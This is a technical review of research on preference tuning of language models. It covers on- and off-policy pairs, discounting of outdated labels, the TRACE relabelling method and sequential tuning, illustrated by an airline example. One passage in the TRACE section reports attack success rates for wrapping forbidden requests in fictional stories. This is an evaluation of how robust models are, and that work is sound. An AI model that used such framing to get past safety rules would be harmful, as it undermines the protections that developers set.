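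Phi-2 did better with off-policy data from every starting point, though the smallest gap was 0.2 points. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points. Some of Phi-2's gaps could therefore be noise.

The second-round comparison isn't perfectly even, because an on-policy round always brings new text, while the off-policy rounds seem to reuse the same pairs. Llama's gain of 0.1 points from its second off-policy round may partly reflect this repetition. Each round also used its starting model as the reference model, so the judge's preferences accumulated, and a longer or less constrained first round would probably have produced part of the second-round gain.

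### Pairs from a third model

Zephyr's results could depend on whether Zephyr wrote the responses or on what the responses were like. To separate these two explanations, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a pair of responses to every prompt, and PairRM again labelled the pairs. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but like Zephyr's own pairs, they come from a single model.

| Who wrote the pairs | Zephyr after one round | Zephyr after a round of UltraFeedback and then these pairs |
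|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool of models | 20.77 | 23.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.53 | 29.32 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.70 | 33.28 |

In the first round, Llama's pairs were no better for Zephyr than Zephyr's own, so Zephyr's pairs can't have been so ineffective because they were on-policy. In the second round, Llama's pairs beat UltraFeedback by 5.6 points, and Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama's by another 4. More than half of the apparent benefit of on-policy data was therefore available from another model's responses. Without the length correction, Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own gave almost the same win rate (37.0% and 36.9%).

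Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to two properties of the pairs, intra-diversity and quality. Intra-diversity is their term for the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives the chosen and rejected responses. It fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback pairs and stayed near zero for Llama pairs, as expected when one model answers the same prompt twice. Llama's responses were also of higher quality. After correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly picked Llama response to the *chosen* UltraFeedback response in 59% of comparisons. On this account, Zephyr needed contrasting pairs first and high-quality pairs later.

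### Whether the two stages explain the pattern

Sun and colleagues generalize this into a hypothesis that preference tuning has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has not yet learned the labeller's preferences and rarely produces responses that match them, so it learns most from diverse pairs. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already produces fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

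They also propose a test that finds a model's stage before any training. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two responses $y_1,y_2$ from the current policy and two stored responses $y'_1,y'_2$, and have the judge compare each of the policy's responses with each stored one. The boundary score is the share of comparisons that the policy wins:

$$B=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers }y_i\text{ to }y'_j\big]$$

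where $N$ is the number of prompts and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score above 0.5 puts the model in the second stage, so the developer should sample. A score below 0.5 favours the stored pairs. The researchers estimate the cost at about 3% of one pass of DPO training.

Llama scored between 0.62 and 0.69, and Phi-2 between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr scored 0.40 at the start and 0.66 after a round of UltraFeedback. In each case, the test correctly predicted which data would work better. After a round on its own responses, Zephyr scored 0.58, but UltraFeedback then helped it more. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B always scored below 0.5, and off-policy data always worked better for them. With DPO, 14 of the test's 15 predictions were correct, although Pythia's three are weak evidence because it never won even 3% of its comparisons. With the SLiC loss,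 the test also failed badly once, when Llama scored 0.66 after an off-policy round but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

That is a good record for a cheap test, but it doesn't establish that the stages exist. The derivation begins with an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined so that the judge's preferences satisfy

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

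and asks whether the policy or the source of the stored responses ranks pairs more like $\pi_G$. To make this practical, Sun and colleagues assume that each source finds its own responses more probable than the other's. Agreement with the judge is then simply the share of comparisons that a source wins. So the boundary score measures whose responses the judge likes better, and a plainer rule would make the same predictions: train on the better responses.

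The researchers point out that one model can be in both stages at once, depending on the stored data or the judge. A "stage" therefore describes a combination of model, dataset and judge, which is quite different from a phase that every model passes through.

The simpler rule isn't sufficient either. GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama's responses better than UltraFeedback's, but they helped Zephyr much less in the first round. The stage hypothesis attributes this to diversity, which the boundary score doesn't measure. If the researchers had used the score to choose between Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own at the start, it would presumably have favoured Llama's, but the two turned out to be equally good. The claim about diversity therefore rests on one model and one alternative dataset. The stages mostly redescribe the results, though they include a useful observation about contrast.

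The airline could run the test on its stored answers in an afternoon, provided the judge applies the new guidelines. If last year's reward model were the judge, the padded answers would probably score higher, and the result would favor training on them.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended ones

An average over all of a benchmark's prompts can hide opposite effects on different kinds of prompts. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) suspected this from earlier results, including those in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That study trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, which uses fresh responses. Averaged over the datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Overall, it scored only 0.7 points higher.

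Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and changed only the data, because PPO and DPO differ in more than the source of the responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took the off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled several responses to each prompt from the model before training, then used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to select the best and worst.

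With on-policy data, the win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Response length didn't explain the difference, since the advantage of on-policy training did not grow as responses became longer.

This pattern is plausible, because a model learns most from its own mistakes when only one answer is right and may benefit from seeing other models' answers when many are good. But the evidence is weak, because each category contains only some of the 805 prompts. A category with 50 prompts would have a standard error of about six points on each score, larger than either deficit on open-ended tasks. The result for mathematics and coding has more support, since it agrees with PPO's advantages in the earlier study and with Lanchantin and colleagues' large gains from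 sampling on mathematics problems.

The airline can check whether a reply is correct about a fare's refund rules, but tone has no correct answer to check against. If the pattern holds, the same stored dataset could be a poor substitute for sampling on refund questions and a decent one on tone. The airline's preferences have also changed on tone, so the stored *responses* may be most useful on the prompts where the stored *labels* are least reliable.

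### Mixing stored and fresh pairs

If the two sources have complementary strengths, it makes sense to combine them. Li and Khashabi drew half of the pairs from each and trained with ordinary DPO, keeping the total number of pairs the same as in the single-source runs. They repeated this with a second starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 with only supervised fine-tuning, and with a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

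| Starting model and dataset | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

The mixture scored highest in all four cases, beating HyPO by 1.5 to 3 points. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds a penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. The headline gain of 6.03 points over single-source training matches the average gain for Tulu 3 alone, while the average for Llama 3.1 is about 3 points.

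The two middle columns are nearly equal in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the stage hypothesis. Tulu 3 starts at almost the same score as Zephyr did, but Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses, while Tulu 3 gained slightly less from UltraFeedback than from its own. This difference may come from how the researchers built the pairs. Sun and colleagues sampled two responses and used both, so many of Zephyr's pairs probably contained two similar answers. Taking the best and worst of several responses gives on-policy pairs more contrast. The apparent effect of training stage could therefore be partly due to how the responses were sampled. The judges also differed greatly in size.

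Making the responses more varied did not by itself reproduce the benefit of mixing, and it made them worse. When Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, the win rate fell from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting Llama 3.1 for different answers reduced it to 21.4%. UltraFeedback's responses differ from the model's own because they come from other models, some of which produce better responses.

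The researchers also compared four rules for choosing which stored pairs to keep: those whose responses have the highest total reward, those to which the starting model assigns the highest probability, those with the largest reward gap, and those whose two responses are least alike. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except when they kept half of the data. Mixing the top 40% by total reward with an equal amount of on-policy data improved on the plain mixture.

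This is fairly direct evidence about what makes a stored response useful, because every rule selected responses from the same collection. The quality of a response mattered more than how likely the model was to write it. However, the rule based on probability added up log-probabilities over the whole response, which favours short ones, so a rule that corrected for length might have done better.

### The quality of the chosen response

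The two responses in a preference pair don't contribute equally to training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) collected five responses of different quality for each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with the same 27-billion-parameter reward model that Li and Khashabi used, and trained Tulu 3 on different combinations. Each result is the average of three runs.

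| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Best | Middle | 34.2 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by about 3 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by almost 11. In these runs, improving the chosen response also widened the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised the score by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only about 1 point.

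They explain the asymmetry with a formula for the policy that DPO converges to. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset and $\pi_l$ that of rejected responses. If the dataset draws the two independently for each prompt,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, it reduces to $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\pi_w$, so the policy imitates the chosen responses. Replacing one kind of bad rejected response with another mostly changes the ratio where $\pi_w$ is already tiny and has little effect on what the policy writes.

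When the chosen responses are fixed and the policy keeps supplying fresh rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ does almost the same thing as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO scored 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8%. A team that refreshes only the rejected responses is therefore still teaching the model to write like the stored chosen ones. For example, an airline whose chosen responses are last year's long, deferential answers would still be training its model to write that way.

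"Quality" here means quality according to the reward model that ranked the responses, and the ranking also decides which response counts as chosen. Reversing every label would swap $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and invert the ratio. Labels still matter despite the finding that chosen responses dominate, because they determine which text the policy will imitate.

Fresh responses helped more when the chosen responses in the stored data were good. Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by using some of the policy's own responses as rejected ones. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Doubling the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

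### Pairs from weaker models

The strongest case for off-policy data is the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) summarizes the hypothesis as saying that the relative gap in quality between the two responses drives the improvement, and that developers can create this gap by having a larger and a smaller model write them. The subtitle of the 2025 paper makes the bolder claim that tuning on weak data can yield strong gains. If that is right, the data can help even when the chosen response is worse than what the policy already writes, so old data would not be obsolete just because it came from weaker models. Olmo 3 uses this kind of gap by pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

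The formula from Pan and colleagues shows how this could work. Suppose that short, candid answers make up 60% of the airline's chosen responses and 40% of its rejected ones, and that the new model already gives such answers 70% of the time. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 1.5 for these answers and two thirds for the rest. With $\beta=1$, DPO multiplies the odds of a short, candid answer by $1.5/0.667=2.25$, which raises the model's rate from 70% to 84%. The model improves even though it already gave such answers more often than they appear in the chosen responses, because training increases whatever is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones and can raise its rate above that in the chosen responses.

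The same calculation applies to a direction that the developer no longer wants. Last year's labels swap the 60% and the 40%, and the model drops from 70% to 51%. Both changes are much larger at smaller values of $\beta$.

Delta learning is compatible with the finding that a wider gap adds only about a point, though the two seem to conflict. All the pairs in that experiment already had a clear gap, and Pan and colleagues argue that additional contrast helps less once there is enough of it. Their good results also came from chosen responses that were strong in absolute terms. It can both be true that a gap is necessary and that, given a gap, better chosen responses help more.

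Zhang and colleagues found a less encouraging result for weak data while studying preference tuning in several European languages. In their main method, a model writes 64 responses to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them, and the best response is paired with one about two standard deviations below the average. To test off-policy data, they trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B, a model a third of its size, and kept everything else the same. EuroLLM-9B improved by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and got slightly worse in some languages. They conclude that the shortfall is due to the responses' origin, not their quality.

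The figures support a weaker conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues trained on all seven languages together, EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points from its own responses and 0.2 from aya-3B's, though aya-3B's responses gave the better result in Danish and Italian. The difference was largest when they trained on Italian alone, where the model's own responses raised the score by 3.6 points and aya-3B's lowered it by 0.5. These benchmarks mostly test reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, which preference tuning changes little. Ivison and colleagues had likewise found that factual knowledge stayed within about a point of the starting model on all 14 of their datasets. The only off-policy source was also a smaller model, so the differences could come from the quality of its responses rather than from their being off-policy. A run with responses from a stronger model would have helped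 to decide between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also compared sampling once before training with sampling continuously (online DPO). On the Danish tasks, sampling once improved EuroLLM by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They describe this result as suggestive because it covers one language and the online version had fewer samples per prompt.

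### A response's age and its source

The off-policy responses in these benchmarks came from other models, although the benchmarks are often cited as evidence about old data. According to Li and Khashabi, UltraFeedback's responses came from models ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. None came from an earlier snapshot of the model in training. The only responses that became stale in the strict sense were some of the on-policy ones, which the researchers sampled before training.

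Sun and colleagues could have tested age directly with one more run. After Zephyr's first round on UltraFeedback, they could have trained it on pairs it had generated before that round. These pairs would have come from the same model as the fresh ones but been one round older. The comparison would still have mixed age with quality, since the earlier Zephyr generated worse responses, but the third model's pairs give some idea of how to control for that. Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data remains the closest to comparing the same responses at different ages.

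Responses from other models may be better or worse than a model's own, they vary more within a pair, and they may be improbable under that model. In the first round, UltraFeedback's responses were better than Zephyr's own and contrasted more within pairs, while in the second round Zephyr's own responses were better than the stored ones. Both results could have occurred even if the data's age had no effect. If an airline's stored pairs came from last year's version of the same model, they would lack UltraFeedback's variety and its occasional GPT-4 answers, so Zephyr's gain of 12.7 points is a poor guide to how well those pairs would work.

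Weighted preference optimization (WPO) reweights stored pairs instead of generating new ones. Each pair's weight increases with its probability under the current policy, so that the stored data act more like on-policy data. WPO is based on the idea that off-policy responses are less useful because they are improbable under the current policy. If that is right, weighting should recover much of the benefit of sampling new responses with little extra computation. Ackermann and colleagues apply similar reasoning to reward models. Li and Khashabi's filtering results give some reason for doubt, since selecting pairs by probability did worse than selecting them by reward. However, they tested only one model, and they discarded pairs outright, which is cruder than giving them less weight. Neither WPO's weights nor those of Ackermann and colleagues can correct an outdated label.

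AlpacaEval scores responses by GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, with a statistical correction for length, and those preferences don't change when a developer's do. Zephyr's responses had more than tripled in length by the time it reached its best score. An airline's assistant that had learned to refuse a refund in two frank sentences might lose to GPT-4's longer answer, even if its response was exactly what the airline wanted. The benchmark measures progress towards one fixed target, so it can't show whether old labels have pulled a model towards a different one. PairRM's labels have a similar limitation, and a later reward model ranks some of the labelled responses differently.

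Only one result in these studies offers some evidence on labels that conflict with the developer's aims. Ivison and colleagues included comparisons from Chatbot Arena among their 14 datasets, and found that training on them with DPO cut TÜLU 2's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. They suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. With PPO, which trains on fresh responses, the 2023 data still reduced the score to 79.4. The responses in the dataset may have contributed, and the labels had not become outdated, since they never matched a safety-minded developer's aims. Even so, the results are consistent with fresh text weakening the effect of unwanted labels without removing it.

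## Experiments in which the preferences themselves change

In a few studies, the labeller's standard changes. In the most direct of these, *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) kept a set of stored responses fixed, changed the labels partway through a simulated history, and checked which labels the model learned.

### Preferences with dates

The usual Bradley-Terry model has a single reward $r^*(x,y)$ for all time. Son and colleagues let the reward depend on the time $t$ of the judgement:

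$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\text{ at time }t)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1,t)-r^*(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$ but has only pairs from earlier times. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the method that Son and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and multiplies each pair's contribution by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}=-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l,t)\in\mathcal{D}}\gamma^{\,T-t-1}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

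The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

In the experiments, the history has 100 steps and the present is step 101. With $\gamma=0.95$, the weight is 1 for a pair from step 100, about 0.51 for step 87, about 0.08 for step 51, and about 0.006 for step 1. Old pairs push harder as the model moves away from their labels, and the discount limits this too. A pair's push can never exceed its weight, so a pair from step 51 can push at most about 8% as hard as the newest pairs can.

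If every step has the same number of pairs, the discount changes how much of the total weight the old labels hold:

| Labels change at step | Old labels' share, ordinary DPO | Old labels' share, NS-DPO with $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

With the latest change, only a fifth of the pairs have new labels, but those pairs hold almost two thirds of the weight.

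### What the regret bound guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here means the gap in reward, under today's preferences, between the best available policy and the trained one. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features that describe a response and to the square root of the total drift in preferences. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. Halving the standard bounds for preferences that never change takes only four times as many.

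The discount has to be weak enough that the model learns from enough pairs to avoid picking up noise, but strong enough that it doesn't learn preferences that no longer hold. In the proof, $\gamma$ falls as the drift increases, so the developer has to know a limit on the drift in advance, which an airline would struggle to estimate.

The proof also assumes a similar number of pairs at every step, so a larger dataset covers a longer history. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the total drift grows along with the data and the bound stops shrinking. Adding pairs from a longer history then doesn't guarantee a better model.

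### Three simulated histories

Son and colleagues built preference histories from existing data so that they would know exactly when the preferences changed. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The test pairs always followed the preferences of step 101.

- **Country opinions.** GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions on world affairs, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The first 33 steps use American preferences, and the last 33 use those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In between, the preferences move gradually from one country to the other. The researchers kept answers whose shares differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and trained on 10,000 pairs.
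- **UltraFeedback.** Each of 10,000 pairs gets a random date. PairRM, the small preference model that Sun and colleagues used, labels the pairs before the change, and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, labels the later ones. The change comes at step 51, 66 or 81, and the two models disagree on 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the pairs.
- **Helpfulness, then safety.** The pairs come from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dialogues. ArmoRM produces separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and the labels follow the first score early on and the second later. The change is either sudden or spread over the middle third of the history. There are 15,000 training pairs.

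The baselines were ordinary DPO, IPO, and a version of DPO that adds the date to each prompt.

### When DPO learned the old preferences

On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences when the change came late and almost every label flipped. On the hardest settings of the two datasets with sudden changes, its reward accuracy was up to 20 points lower than NS-DPO's. However, Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO as robust on UltraFeedback because its accuracy stayed above 50%, which is a low standard because guessing would also reach 50%.

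When at most 70% of the labels flipped, DPO and NS-DPO performed about equally well. In these settings, the current target would reverse 25% to 56% of the training labels (the share of old pairs multiplied by the flip rate), so DPO apparently still worked when a large minority, or even a slight majority, of labels were outdated. The 70% threshold did not hold on the helpfulness and safety data, where NS-DPO still did better at that flip rate, the lowest tested, as the change moved closer to the present.

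Reward accuracy may also miss some of the damage, because it measures only which response ranks higher. In the earlier calculation with mixed labels, the short answer still ranked higher when 25% of the labels were old. The pair would therefore count as correct, even though customers would see the long answer about four times as often as with new labels alone.

Gradual change was harmful too. When the labels moved slowly from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. On the country opinions, NS-DPO scored above 60%, while DPO and IPO scored around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. Step 101 did not appear in the training data, so the model would have had to infer from a number in the prompt that the most recent labels applied.

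Son and colleagues only compared discounting with deletion in a toy problem with 16 possible responses and eight features. Training only on a window of recent steps eventually reached accuracy similar to discounting, but took more training steps. Accuracy fell when the window was long enough to include conflicting preferences. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

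### Limits of the simulation

The clearest failures occurred only when preferences changed more than they would in most revisions of a company's guidelines. At the airline, for instance, the old verdicts on fare rules still hold. At a flip rate of 100%, every old label is wrong, which is close to the worst case for DPO and the best case for any method that ignores old labels.

For the helpfulness and safety data, the researchers set the discount using the date of the change. Their formula for a change at step $s$ is $\gamma=1-\ln(100)/(100-s)$, which gives about 0.76 when $s$ is 81. The old pairs then have less than 1% of the total weight. This effectively deletes them, which a developer who knew the date could do without a new loss function. The UltraFeedback test is fairer in this respect, because $\gamma$ was 0.95 regardless of when the change occurred.

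Discounting requires dated labels, and it reduces the weight of old ones whether or not they still hold. At $\gamma=0.95$, the 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs have the total weight of about 2,000 new ones. Son and colleagues found no loss from this when preferences stayed the same, perhaps because 2,000 pairs were enough to learn the ranking. The airline might lose more if some situations, such as a passenger dying before the flight, appear only in its oldest data.

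The discount also doesn't stop old preferences from entering through the reference model. Son and colleagues followed the original DPO recipe and built that model by fine-tuning on all the preferred responses, including those preferred only under the old labels. Reward accuracy can't detect preferences acquired this way, because implied rewards measure only the change from the reference model.

Reward accuracy was also the only measure in the language-model experiments, and Tang and colleagues found that it is a poor indicator of how well a model writes. The study therefore shows that outdated labels can determine how a fairly old 7-billion-parameter model ranks responses, but it doesn't show what such a model would write to a customer.

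### Sorting old pairs under new rules

A developer with written rules can be more selective than a discount. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, describe a method called TRACE that checks each stored pair against the new rules. It starts with a model already trained on the old pairs. An AI judge, GPT-4o in the released code, reads both responses in a pair and decides whether each one complies. The result determines what training does with the pair:

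| Does the chosen response comply? | Does the rejected one? | Action | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | *Invert*: swap the labels | A padded answer beat a short, candid one |
| No | No | *Punish*: make both less likely | One long apology beat another |
| Yes | Either | *Retain*: keep the model close to its old behaviour | Correct fare rules beat invented ones |

The second row addresses what Sen Sharma and colleagues call the false dichotomy problem. If the old winner is now unacceptable, it doesn't follow that the old loser is acceptable, so swapping every conflicting label would teach the model to imitate some bad responses. For these pairs, TRACE uses the loss

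$$-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

which falls as both responses become less likely than they were under the old model. It gives no hint of what the model should write instead. As an option, another language model can write a compliant answer, which then becomes the chosen response in a new pair with the old winner as the rejected one. This combines relabelling with regeneration and requires new text only where the stored responses are both unusable.

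TRACE also estimates which conflicting pairs are most useful to train on. It computes the gradient on a small batch of pairs that follow the new rules, then compares it with the gradient for each conflicting pair. Conflicting pairs that would move the model in the same direction as the batch get more weight.

The judge's yes-or-no verdicts work better for rules about what a model may say than for matters of degree. In slides for a conference talk, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that if both responses comply, the pair has no new preference signal and goes into the retained group. Suppose the old winner has one unnecessary apology and the loser has none. A judge may accept both, and training would then preserve the old preference for the apologetic answer even though the airline now prefers the other.

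### How well sorting and relabelling worked

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with documented categories of harm, after rewriting the dataset's rules. The new rules rank the categories by severity, allow exceptions for educational or therapeutic answers, and add requirements such as acknowledging uncertainty. In one example, the old model refuses to discuss a user's anxiety, and the new one suggests breathing exercises and professional help.

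They also built a dataset in which they knew exactly how the preferences had changed. GPT-4o answered 30,000 prompts twice, once following an old policy and once breaking it. The new policy keeps the old rules on fraud and copyright, replaces the ban on personal attacks with a call for sharp, confrontational criticism, and extends the ban on medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine.

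Annotators compared responses from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, they preferred TRACE to U2A, a method that only suppresses unwanted responses, in 82% of comparisons on the safety data and 85% on the synthetic data. But they preferred full retraining with DPO on relabelled pairs to TRACE in 68% of comparisons on the safety data and 75% on the synthetic data. In the 2025 description, TRACE moves a model from the new policy back to the old one, but the annotators judge by the new policy. Unless this is a mistake in the text, the win rates are hard to interpret.

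Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) later released results from a conference version under the same title, including how often generated responses complied with the new rules. With 20,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B complied 70.7% of the time after TRACE and 52.2% after "naive oracle DPO", which trains on the judge's labels without the rest of the method. With 5,000 pairs, the figures were 55.9% and 35.9%. The gaps were similar in size for Gemma-2-9B.

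The code page for *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for another baseline trained on relabelled pairs, "DPO-Gold", which scores 73.8% against 70.2% for TRACE. The project's pages don't explain how the two baselines differ. TRACE is either far better than ordinary DPO or slightly worse, depending on which baseline a developer's own relabelling would resemble.

When the researchers corrupted 20% of the new labels, compliance fell to 62.4% for DPO-Gold and 61.5% for TRACE. The compliance scores are probably somewhat too high, because the code uses GPT-4o both to label the pairs and to score the results.

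After relabelling, between about a quarter and almost half of the generated responses still broke the new rules. Some of these failures are probably old behaviour, but a response can also fail because it omits something that the new rules require and the old data never contained. The result tables don't include the old model's compliance rate, so they can't show how much of its behaviour survived.

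The new rules were also less resistant to attack when taught by TRACE than by full retraining (DPO-Gold). Wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story succeeded 11% of the time against DPO-Gold, 27% against TRACE and 25% against U2A. These figures contradict the 2025 paper's description of TRACE's resistance as nearly indistinguishable from that of full retraining. TRACE updates a model that has already learned the old rules and uses that model as its reference, so the calculation of how rewards add across rounds would predict some residue of the old rules. However, TRACE and DPO-Gold also use different losses.

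Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its old behaviour on retained pairs raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1. Penalising every pair instead of sorting them reduced compliance to 58.1%. The researchers didn't report a run that deleted the conflicting pairs, which would have taken the least work.

### One preference after another

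Developers often tune a model on one preference dataset and later on another. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it with DPO on two objectives in both orders. The second stage used the model from the first as its reference. After each stage, they measured the average margin, the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, always relative to the original model. A margin of zero means training has not changed the preference.

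The paper's helpfulness and harmlessness data, again from Anthropic's dialogues, come closest to a change in the preferences themselves. The two sets share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with reversed labels, but training on either set moved the model against the preferences in the other. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, adds the effect of each dataset when the model trained on that dataset first.

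| Training order | Preference measured | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmless (old) | 0.925 | 0.707 | 0.563 |
| | Helpful (new) | −0.508 | 0.283 | 0.223 |
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpful (old) | 0.731 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| | Harmless (new) | −0.362 | 0.609 | 0.563 |

Adding the separate effects of the two stages predicts the final margins fairly well, as the theory of training with a moving reference model suggested. The second stage moved the model about as far as it would have without the first, but from a worse starting point. Helpfulness training reached a reward accuracy of 66.1% on the original model and only 57.8% after harmlessness training. Harmlessness training reached 67.0% when it came first and 59.7% when it came second. Training on the earlier preference therefore lowered accuracy on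 the later one by 7 or 8 points. Accuracy on the earlier preference stayed above the neutral 50%.

Models retain more of their earlier training when the later data have little to do with it. After Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on verbosity preferences, its accuracy on them was 86.1%, and later training for coherence lowered this only to 80.1%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness supported each other, and helpfulness training increased the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. They also found that the second-stage updates were almost orthogonal to the direction of the earlier objective, which gives little support to the idea that the two sets of gradients directly conflict.

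An airline that trained a model to give long answers and then trained it further on new preference data about accuracy would probably still get long answers. To shorten them, it would need preference pairs that specifically favour short answers. But this evidence again comes from measuring how a model ranks stored responses, and Bhandari and colleagues generated no text for their comparison.

### Whether later preference training changes what a model writes

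*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured generated text. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

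Supervised fine-tuning set the models' positions, often very early. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it became more supportive of immigration and barely more neutral.

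Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed these positions much less. For the three topics reported in detail, DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, raised the probability of supporting climate action by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets taking nearly the same positions, so that the labels carry little information about which position to prefer. When they built pairs whose responses clearly differed in values, preference training could change what the models wrote, though how much depended on the algorithm.

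This is evidence that habits from an earlier stage can persist in generated text, though the habits here were opinions learned from fine-tuning examples, and no developer had revised a preference label. It also suggests why fresh pairs might fail to remove an old habit. If today's model answers every refund question at length, two new samples will both be long, and even a judge with the right guidelines can't express much of a preference for brevity. The airline would have to prompt for shorter answers, draw more samples, or have someone write short answers.

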